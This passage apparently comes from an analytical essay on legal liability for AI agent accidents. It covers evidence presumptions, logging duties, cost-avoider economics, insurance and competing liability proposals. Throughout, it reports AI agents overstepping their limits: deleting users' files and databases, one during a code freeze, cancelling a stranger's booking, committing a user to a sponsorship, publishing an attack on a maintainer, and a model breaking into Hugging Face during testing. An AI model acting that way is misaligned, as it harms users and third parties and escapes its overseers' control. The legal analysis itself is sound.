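- If proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that what she can't prove is likely.

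The maker can try to disprove each presumption. The recitals give the inner workings of an AI system as an example of something that may be too difficult to prove. The owner of the photographs wouldn't have to explain why the model deleted them. She might only need a transcript showing that she asked for a tidy-up and the agent erased a folder she had used the day before.

This works best against the provider of a hosted agent, which either discloses the session or faces the presumption. It works less well if the agent ran on her laptop and she kept no transcript. She may struggle to show that the agent, rather than another program or a family member, deleted the photographs, and the claim could fail before the court orders any disclosure. The maker has to disclose only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so it doesn't break the rule if it can't produce a file that existed only on her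 disk.

The presumption for difficult cases might still help her. It covers difficulty due "in particular" to technical or scientific complexity, so other kinds of difficulty may also count. But a court may have little sympathy for someone who deleted the transcript herself. The maker can also ask the court to order her to disclose the evidence she has, though the directive creates no presumption against a claimant who fails to do so.

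A provider that deletes its logs after 30 days could make the same argument about evidence at its disposal. If courts accept it, providers will have a reason to keep few records, though a provider without records will also find it hard to rebut a presumption.

The user's records matter most to a stranger, but the directive does little to help the stranger get them. It leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so a stranger who sues the maker may not be able to get the user's transcript. If the stranger sues the user for negligence, the directive's rules on evidence don't apply.

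### The logs the AI Act requires

The AI Act requires records only for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). Providers must keep the logs for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*), and so must deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*). For listed uses such as hiring, these duties start in December 2027.

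Each party's duty covers only the logs it controls, so who must keep them depends on where the agent runs. If a recruitment agent runs on its provider's servers, the provider will usually have to keep the logs. If it runs on the employer's computers, the employer usually will, and a 30-day default retention period like Claude Code's would be too short. If each holds part of the record, someone still has to combine the parts.

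The Act lists minimum contents only for the logs of certain biometric identification systems. For other systems, the logs must help to identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The paper *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions aren't enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. A log might record "approved", for example, but not whether the manager had seen the candidates' files. A record of that would be useful evidence, but the Act's wording is general enough for a regulator to accept much less.

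Under the product liability directive, a court must also presume a defect if a product lacks the logging that the law requires. This will rarely help people harmed by office agents. A recruitment agent must keep logs, but it mostly causes harm the directive doesn't cover. An agent that tidies folders normally doesn't have to keep logs, so the presumption wouldn't apply.

### Preserving evidence in the United States

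American claimants get the other side's records through discovery. In federal court, a party must produce relevant documents in its "possession, custody, or control", which can include a transcript that a user could download from their account. A claimant can also subpoena a company that isn't part of the lawsuit. Federal law limits what email and messaging services may disclose of their customers' messages in civil cases, and it is unsettled whether conversations with an agent have the same protection. OpenAI's US terms require most users to go to arbitration, which usually allows less discovery than a court.

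People must preserve relevant evidence once they reasonably expect a lawsuit. Jer Crane contacted lawyers within about a day of losing PocketOS's database, so he probably had to keep his own records of the session from then on. Until users reasonably expect a lawsuit, they can generally let software delete old transcripts on schedule.

If someone carelessly loses irreplaceable electronic evidence, a federal court can act to remedy the harm to the other side. But it can tell a jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable only if the person meant to keep it from their opponent. A user who didn't know about the 30-day default would probably avoid that instruction, but one who deleted the project's records the day after receiving a lawyer's letter probably wouldn't. The EU's presumption doesn't depend on intent, but it applies only against companies liable under the directive.

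Courts can also override a provider's deletion schedule. In May 2025 the federal court hearing the *New York Times*' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted. According to *How Long Does ChatGPT Remember My Data?*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, this covered conversations that users had deleted themselves. The duty to keep new chats ended that September, but under OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company may still keep some deleted files beyond the usual 30 days if the law requires it. The order preserved evidence, but it also kept the chats of people who had nothing to do with the case. A court could not easily preserve transcripts stored on millions of separate laptops in the same way.

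### When several companies' agents work together

Suppose a user asks one company's agent for the cheapest refundable flight. That agent passes the search to a second company's agent but asks only for the cheapest flight. The second agent tells a third to book it, and the user ends up with a €900 ticket she can't return. The third agent's log would show a correct booking. To find the mistake, she needs a record of what the first agent told the second.

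Srinivasan points out that most systems don't record these exchanges, and that the business using the first agent may not know which other agents it called. She proposes that regulators require a log of every handoff, recording which agent acted, who developed it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity linking it to its developer.

Some of the technical work exists. The US standards agency NIST has made agent identity a research priority, and the OpenTelemetry project has published common formats for recording agents' actions. Srinivasan argues that a law is still needed to require companies to use them.

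An identity that names only the developer would help less with local agents. If thousands of people run OpenClaw, a stranger needs to know whose copy cancelled the booking, and its user may have altered the code. Also naming the user would solve this, but every website the agent visited could then learn who sent it. Websites could also use the identities to block agents, as Amazon has tried to do with Comet.

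*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) suggests how a court could use such records. To trace fault back to the people who made or used an AI system, the court would draw a graph of the people, companies and AI systems involved. It would then examine how each system pursued goals (a stand-in for intent), what it predicted (a stand-in for foresight) and its safety design (a stand-in for reasonable care). If no transcript survived, the court could still examine the safety design from the harness's code, but the other two features would be much harder to judge.

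### Tamper-evident logs and privacy

Because users can edit ordinary transcripts, some developers build logs that reveal changes. Each entry includes a short fingerprint calculated from the previous entry, so if someone alters an old entry, the later fingerprints no longer match. Bernstein's *EU AI Act Article 12 evidence pack*, from a software project, describes a log of this kind that an auditor can check offline.

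Someone who controls the whole machine can still delete a chain or rebuild it from the beginning. To detect a rebuilt chain, somebody else has to hold a recent fingerprint of the original. The user's computer could send a fingerprint to an outside service every hour, which would reveal almost nothing about the chain's contents.

The log itself is the larger privacy problem. If Claude Code reads a file containing a password, the password goes into the transcript, and an agent that sorts a mailbox can record other people's messages. Anthropic suggests keeping transcripts for a shorter time to reduce this exposure, but this also destroys evidence sooner.

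Docker, whose software can isolate agents from the rest of a machine, offers businesses a log that contains less private information. It records who made a request, what the request targeted and whether the rules allowed it, but never the prompt or the agent's output. That might be enough to prove that an agent tried to reach a folder, but not to establish whether the user had told it to.

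## Which allocation would prevent the most harm?

Logs help a court decide who should pay after an accident. Economists who study tort law ask which liability rule would lead people to prevent accidents without spending more on prevention than the accidents would cost. For AI agents, the best rule depends on whether the agent runs on a provider's server or a user's laptop, and it doesn't work when the person who caused the harm can't pay.

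### The cheapest cost avoider

The law professor Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that accident law should minimise the total of the harm from accidents and the money spent on preventing them. The law should usually place a loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can prevent it most cheaply. That party will then take a precaution whenever it costs less than paying for the harm. In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff added that a court only has to decide who is best placed to compare these costs and act on the result, and needn't find the best precaution itself.

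Often two parties can each help prevent harm, a case that the economist Steven Shavell analysed. If a provider had to pay for every file its agent deleted, users would have less reason to keep backups. Under a negligence rule, the provider takes reasonable care to avoid liability, and the user takes care because they bear any loss that occurs despite the provider's care. Strict liability can have a similar effect if courts award careless users less compensation.

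*Position*, by Pan, Swaroop and colleagues, applies the same question to agents: "Who is best able to prevent harms?" *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) gives a fuller economic analysis and concludes that developers and the people who deploy agents should share liability, since both can reduce the risk. It says little about where an agent runs, but a simple example shows why that matters.

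### An invented example: losing €10,000 of data

Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent has a 1% chance each year of deleting data worth €10,000 to its user. The expected loss is €100 a year.

If the agent runs on the user's laptop, the user can keep a backup for €30 a year. If the agent then deletes the data, restoring them costs only €500, so the expected loss falls to €5. Alternatively, the provider can make the agent ask before it deletes anything. That costs €20 a year, including the user's time, and cuts the chance of a loss to 0.2%. If the agent runs on the provider's servers, the provider can save regular snapshots of the files for €5, because the files are already on its machines. Restoring a snapshot also costs €500.

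| Where the agent runs | Precaution | Cost of precaution | Remaining expected loss | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | None | €0 | €100 | €100 |
| User's laptop | User's backup | €30 | €5 | €35 |
| User's laptop | Provider's confirmation step | €20 | €20 | €40 |
| Provider's servers | Provider's snapshots | €5 | €5 | €10 |

On these figures, the user should bear the loss when the agent runs on the laptop, and the provider should bear it when it hosts the agent, even if the model, the task and the mistake are the same.

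The result for the laptop, however, assumes that users keep backups. A user who doesn't faces the full €100. If more than about 8% of users neglect their backups, the average cost of leaving the loss with users rises above €40, and it becomes better to place the loss on the provider. Under Calabresi and Hirschoff's test, a party who could act cheaply but predictably won't isn't well placed to avoid the loss. Similarly, if users get so used to approving requests that the confirmation step prevents only half as many deletions, its total cost rises to €80.

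Sometimes both precautions are worth taking. With the original figures, using both a backup and a confirmation step would cost €51, more than either alone. But suppose the data were worth €100,000 and restoring them from a backup cost €5,000 in lost working time. The total would be €80 with the backup alone, €220 with the confirmation step alone, and €60 with both. A good rule would give both the user and the provider a reason to take precautions.

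Current contracts don't make these distinctions. The consumer terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google leave most of the loss with the user wherever the agent runs. A hosting provider whose liability is capped at €240 would expect to pay at most €2.40 a year for this risk, so liability alone gives it no reason to spend €5 on snapshots. It might take snapshots anyway to attract customers. Herbosch accepts that well-informed customers would favour safer agents but doubts that the market is enough, because developers can't fully predict what their agents will do and so can't fully inform customers.

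### Harm that no backup can undo

A backup helps only if the harm is lost data. It wouldn't have restored the Melbourne gym customer's place on the waiting list, released Sebastian Heyneman from his sponsorship or withdrawn the published attack on a software maintainer. Snapshots of a hosted agent's virtual machine wouldn't have helped either, because these harms happened outside the machine.

In cases like these, the victim can rarely prevent the harm. The gym customer, for example, didn't know an agent was involved. Herbosch argues that leaving the loss with victims prevents no harm, because they can't change their behaviour in response, so the developer and the deployer should normally share it. Both can help prevent harm. The developer can train a model once, for every user, not to cancel other people's bookings, while only the user knows what the task is and which accounts the agent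 needs.

A website may be able to prevent the harm more easily than either of them. The gym's booking system could have checked who was cancelling. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes certified agents that websites couldn't arbitrarily exclude, and divides responsibility among the website, the agent's provider and the account holder. The website would be responsible for careless authentication. The provider would be responsible when the agent went beyond what the user had authorised or when required logs were missing. The account holder would be responsible for fraudulent instructions and for knowingly overriding required warnings.

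Under that division, the provider of Heyneman's agent would have been mainly responsible for the sponsorship, wherever the agent ran. But the division doesn't clearly cover users who are merely careless. The consultant who left a client's only copy of a database within an agent's reach, for example, hadn't lied to the agent or overridden a warning.

### Users who can't pay

Placing a loss on the cheapest avoider works only if that person can pay for it. Suppose a user has €5,000 in assets and runs an agent with a 1% yearly chance of causing €100,000 of harm to someone else. The expected harm is €1,000 a year, but the user can't lose more than €5,000, so the user's expected cost is €50 a year.

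Now suppose that isolating the agent from other people's data costs €200 and cuts the chance of harm to 0.1%. This would reduce expected harm by €900 but save the user only €45, so a user who considers only the money won't do it. If the harm occurs, the victim collects €5,000 at most. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986.

A negligence rule can reduce this problem. Suppose a cheaper precaution costs €30 and halves the risk. Under strict liability, it cuts the user's expected payment from €50 to €25, so the user won't spend €30 on it. Under negligence, the user owes nothing if the court accepts the precaution as reasonable care, so taking it saves the full €50 and is worth the €30. The user still won't take the €200 measure, because it can't save them more than €50.

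Ramakrishnan makes the same argument about AI companies in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% risk of disaster, but one disaster would cost $1 trillion and the other $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release if the riskier one is more profitable. Under negligence, choosing the safer release could help it persuade a jury that it took reasonable care.

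For ordinary accidents, inability to pay for the damage is mostly a problem with local agents. A large provider can pay for a wiped database, but a private person running a downloaded model often can't, and there may be no company to sue instead.

### Insurance

Insurance gives the victim someone who can pay, and it spreads a rare, large loss over many people. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this was one of the original arguments for strict product liability. In a 1944 California case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, Justice Roger Traynor wrote that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and pass the cost on to the public through its prices.

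According to Yao, HSB, part of the insurer Munich Re, introduced AI liability insurance for small businesses in March 2026. Yao also expects existing types of insurance to cover some accidents. Product liability insurance might cover an agent that chooses a harmful way of carrying out its task, and professional liability insurance might cover bad advice. Agents that abandon their task altogether might need separate insurance.

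A business's ordinary liability policy may not cover harm caused by an AI agent. Standard general liability policies in the United States cover damage to tangible property and don't treat electronic data as tangible, so they may not cover a client's deleted database even if no AI was involved. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, has also offered optional exclusions for generative AI since January 2026. An agent built on a language model could easily fall within such an exclusion. Private users have a similar gap because household liability policies generally focus on injuries and physical damage.

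The argument for compulsory insurance is that some users can't pay for the harm their agents cause. If the user in the example had to insure against the full €100,000, a fair premium would be €1,000 without the isolation and €100 with it, ignoring the insurer's costs. The user would then have good reason to spend €200 on isolation, because it would cut the premium by €900. Motor insurance works in much the same way.

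This depends on the insurer knowing whether the user has taken the precaution. If everyone pays the same premium, the user again saves nothing by taking it, and may be even less careful because the insurer will pay. Yao suggests using agents' logs and safety features to set premiums. That would be easier with hosted agents, since the provider could confirm that its isolation was switched on. On a laptop, the user can change the settings after buying the policy, and the insurer won't know unless it monitors the machine. Insurers also have few public accidents from which to estimate the risk.

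Compulsory insurance for users would also be difficult to enforce, because copies of OpenClaw aren't registered the way cars are. Placing the duty on companies would be more practical. *Delegation Rights* suggests that high-risk agent providers might have to hold insurance or post a bond before certification. But this leaves out fully local agents built from free software, whose users are the least likely to be able to pay. An industry-funded compensation scheme could cover the victims of these agents, though careful companies would then be paying for harm caused by other people's negligence.

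### Should whoever runs the model pay?

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an essay written after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during testing, proposes that whoever deploys a model should be liable for its actions as if they had acted themselves. Where the law requires intent, a court would ask whether the AI had it.

In the essay's examples, responsibility depends on who runs the model, not on who made it or owns the hardware. Anthropic would be responsible for Claude even when it runs on Google's computers. Google would be responsible if it ran Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model. A private person would be responsible for a DeepSeek model they ran at home or in a rented cloud.

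For a hosted agent, this rule puts the loss on the provider, which matches the recommendation in the invented example. Read literally, it also puts the loss on the provider when Claude Code runs on a laptop, because Anthropic still runs the model. The user would then have little reason to keep a backup or leave the sandbox on, unless courts reduced compensation for carelessness. With a fully local agent, the user bears the whole loss, but can't retrain the model and may have no money to cover it. The rule is also unclear about products like Cursor, where one company builds the agent and another runs the model.

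The main advantage of strict liability is that a company couldn't escape liability by staying ignorant of its model's dangers. Under negligence, a company that tests its model and finds a risk creates evidence that can be used against it. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would only partly solve this problem, because evidence that a company knew about a danger can still lead to punitive damages.

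The proposal's weakest part is that it covers criminal as well as civil liability. One commenter replied that if a dog bites someone, its owner should pay the medical bills, but the law shouldn't treat the owner as having bitten the victim. Another pointed out that individuals could set up a limited company to run their agents. That would weaken the civil rule too, since the company could have as little money as the user with €5,000. A third raised compulsory insurance, which would address that problem better than prosecution.

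### Herbosch's changes to tort law

Herbosch thinks existing tort law needs adjusting more than replacing. He would make developers strictly liable for most harm their agents cause, except when the harm comes from a deployer's informed and voluntary choice or when the agent's benefits go largely to other people. Deployers would be liable only for negligence, but courts would expect more care from those who understood the agent's limitations better.

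He suggests treating inadequate training as a manufacturing defect to get closer to strict liability without new legislation. Makers are normally strictly liable for manufacturing defects, whereas claims about design often depend on what was reasonable. Ramakrishnan's account of the law suggests this would be difficult, because a manufacturing defect is generally a flaw in one particular item, such as a cracked bottle, while a badly trained model behaves the same way in every copy. A court would also need some standard for adequate training, which would again raise the question of what was reasonable.

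The agent's location would matter less under this approach than under the no-fault rule. The developer would be liable for inadequate training whether the model stayed on a server or was downloaded. The user's duty could still vary, because a programmer who has read the warning about switching off Codex's sandbox has made an informed choice, while someone using a hosted agent may be unable to see how well the provider has isolated it. Herbosch expects courts to treat agents as products, though the provider of a hosted agent might still argue that it supplies a service.

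He would share some losses through compulsory insurance or subsidies when an agent's benefits go to people who don't pay for it, because developers might otherwise build too few useful systems. His examples are safer cars and drug research. A coding agent's benefits go mostly to the customer who pays for it, so the argument gives coding companies little reason to expect such help. The main changes he proposes also wouldn't compensate people who lose only money.

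### What did the user and the agent plan together?

Yao's *Acting with AI* sorts accidents by how the agent's actions relate to the user's plan. If the user controls each step, the agent is a tool and ordinary product law applies. If the user sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, the agent resembles an independent contractor, and the user isn't normally liable for its methods. If the agent pursues a goal that nobody gave it, Yao compares it to an employee who has left work to run a private errand. The user is then not liable, and the developer is strictly liable for the design.

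Heyneman's agent belongs to the contractor group because it chose the sponsorship as a means to his goal. Its developer could be liable if the agent had no spending cap and didn't ask for confirmation. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given it unlimited authority to pay.

Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers. An agent should get confirmation before any step that is irreversible, financially significant, legally important or likely to affect third parties. It should show how uncertain its advice is, check during long tasks that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep a log that reveals tampering. Claude Code and Codex already ask for approval before technical steps, such as running a command or using the network. Yao wants them to ask before legal steps too, such as accepting a contract. A single permission request at set-up does little to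 prevent harm when an OpenClaw agent works for weeks.

These duties are the same for hosted and local agents, but the treatment of missing logs differs. Yao would let courts count a missing log against whoever controlled the logging. That is the provider for a hosted agent, but for a self-hosted OpenClaw agent it could be the owner, who may never have thought about logs.

On the economic test, the standard sensibly assigns confirmation steps to the party who can build them once for everyone. The contractor comparison works less well, because people who hire a removal company don't give it the keys to their clients' offices. Users often give agents that kind of access, and they can limit it more easily than anyone else. Yao also accepts that the framework doesn't compensate victims when the liable party has no money.

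*Operational Agency*, by Mukherjee and Chang, makes a more modest proposal, a graph of everyone involved that helps courts trace fault under existing liability rules. The graph separates the original developer from anyone who trained the model further. This matters most for local agents, because their owners can change the model or the harness.

Mukherjee and Chang also cite a Roman law under which enslaved people could trade but couldn't themselves be held liable. A master owed the full debt if he had ordered the deal, but only up to the value of the fund if the enslaved person had made the deal while managing a fund the master had provided. Mukherjee and Chang use this law as a precedent for practical legal fictions, not as a rule for agents. Applying it to agents would be dangerous, because a user could give an agent a €50 budget and leave a stranger with the rest of a €100,000 loss.

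### Rules that apply before the accident

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the main basis for suing AI developers, with two additions. Courts would let victims recover purely financial losses when a model does something that would be a serious wrong if a person did it, such as fraud. If a model clearly malfunctioned, the victim could take the case to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless.

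The second addition would help people like Jason Lemkin, whose agent deleted a database during a code freeze. Courts already infer negligence from some accidents, but one traditional version of that rule requires the defendant to have had exclusive control of what caused the harm. That requirement would favour victims of hosted agents. Ramakrishnan prefers a version that requires only that such accidents usually result from a developer's negligence, which could apply equally to an agent on a laptop.

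Ramakrishnan disagrees with Gabriel Weil about how much negligence law can achieve. Weil argues that courts deciding negligence examine only how carefully a company carries out an activity, so the company isn't liable if no known precaution would have stopped a model's behaviour. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be careless. He is more convincing when the model has a known and serious danger. A jury seems less likely to decide that nobody should have released a coding agent because it occasionally deletes a folder.

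Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone isn't enough, even with his additions. It discourages companies from investigating and disclosing risks that outsiders can't easily discover, and it can't deter harm so large that it would bankrupt them. He therefore wants laws that require developers to investigate and reduce risks in advance, with independent experts checking their work. This argument is strongest for catastrophes, since ordinary deletions won't bankrupt a large provider and their cause is often clear within days of a public complaint.

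Advance rules could still be useful for smaller harms, because they can protect third parties even when the user can't pay for the damage. For example, a law could require every commercial harness to ask before taking an irreversible action. A US bill, the AI AGENT Act, is a partial step toward such a rule. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, it would require agents for consumers to have authorisation that is limited in scope and that the user can withdraw, and to keep records of their actions. However, a user could remove such checks from an open-source harness.

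### Would providers move agents onto users' machines?

Suppose a law made providers pay for accidents on their own servers and left users to pay for accidents on their own machines. In the invented example, hosting the agent would cost the provider €10 a year in snapshots and repairs. Moving it to the user's laptop would save the provider that €10 but cost the user €35, raising the total by €25.

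Customers who understood the risk would prevent this by paying €10 more for the hosted version rather than facing €35 at home. But customers who noticed only the subscription price would choose the laptop version, and the provider would have a reason to promote it.

Nobody appears to have tested whether liability changes where companies run their agents. After the ruling on Perplexity's Comet, law firms advised AI companies to route agents' requests through users' devices, which suggests that companies at least consider liability when they make this choice. Ramakrishnan describes a close parallel in how developers release models. An attack is harder to trace to a downloaded model than to a hosted one, so liability can reward developers for offering downloads, the riskier option. Negligence adds a restraint that strict liability lacks, because a court might find that choice careless.

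Providers have commercial reasons to keep hosting agents. A hosted agent can keep working while the user's laptop is shut, and the largest models don't fit on a laptop. Saving €10 a year on lost files probably wouldn't outweigh those advantages, but avoiding the risk of paying for a €100,000 break-in might. Liability for harm to third parties is therefore likely to give providers a stronger incentive to move agents onto users' machines than liability for lost files would.

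Under the no-fault rule, a provider could avoid liability in a different way, by shipping a smaller model for the user to run. Moving only the harness to the user's machine wouldn't help, because the provider would still be running the model. The essay says that companies couldn't avoid liability by using open-source models, which is true if they run the models but not if they only supply them.

A rule based on control would be harder to avoid. The provider would be liable for the model's training, the harness's default settings and the updates it supplies, wherever the agent runs. The user would be liable for the access they grant and the safeguards they remove. If both were at fault, a third party could recover the full loss from either. The EU's test of manufacturer's control already works partly this way. A provider that moved its agent to the user's machine would still have to pay for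 harm caused by a dangerous default. The move would mainly spare it liability for losses that the user could have prevented with a backup.
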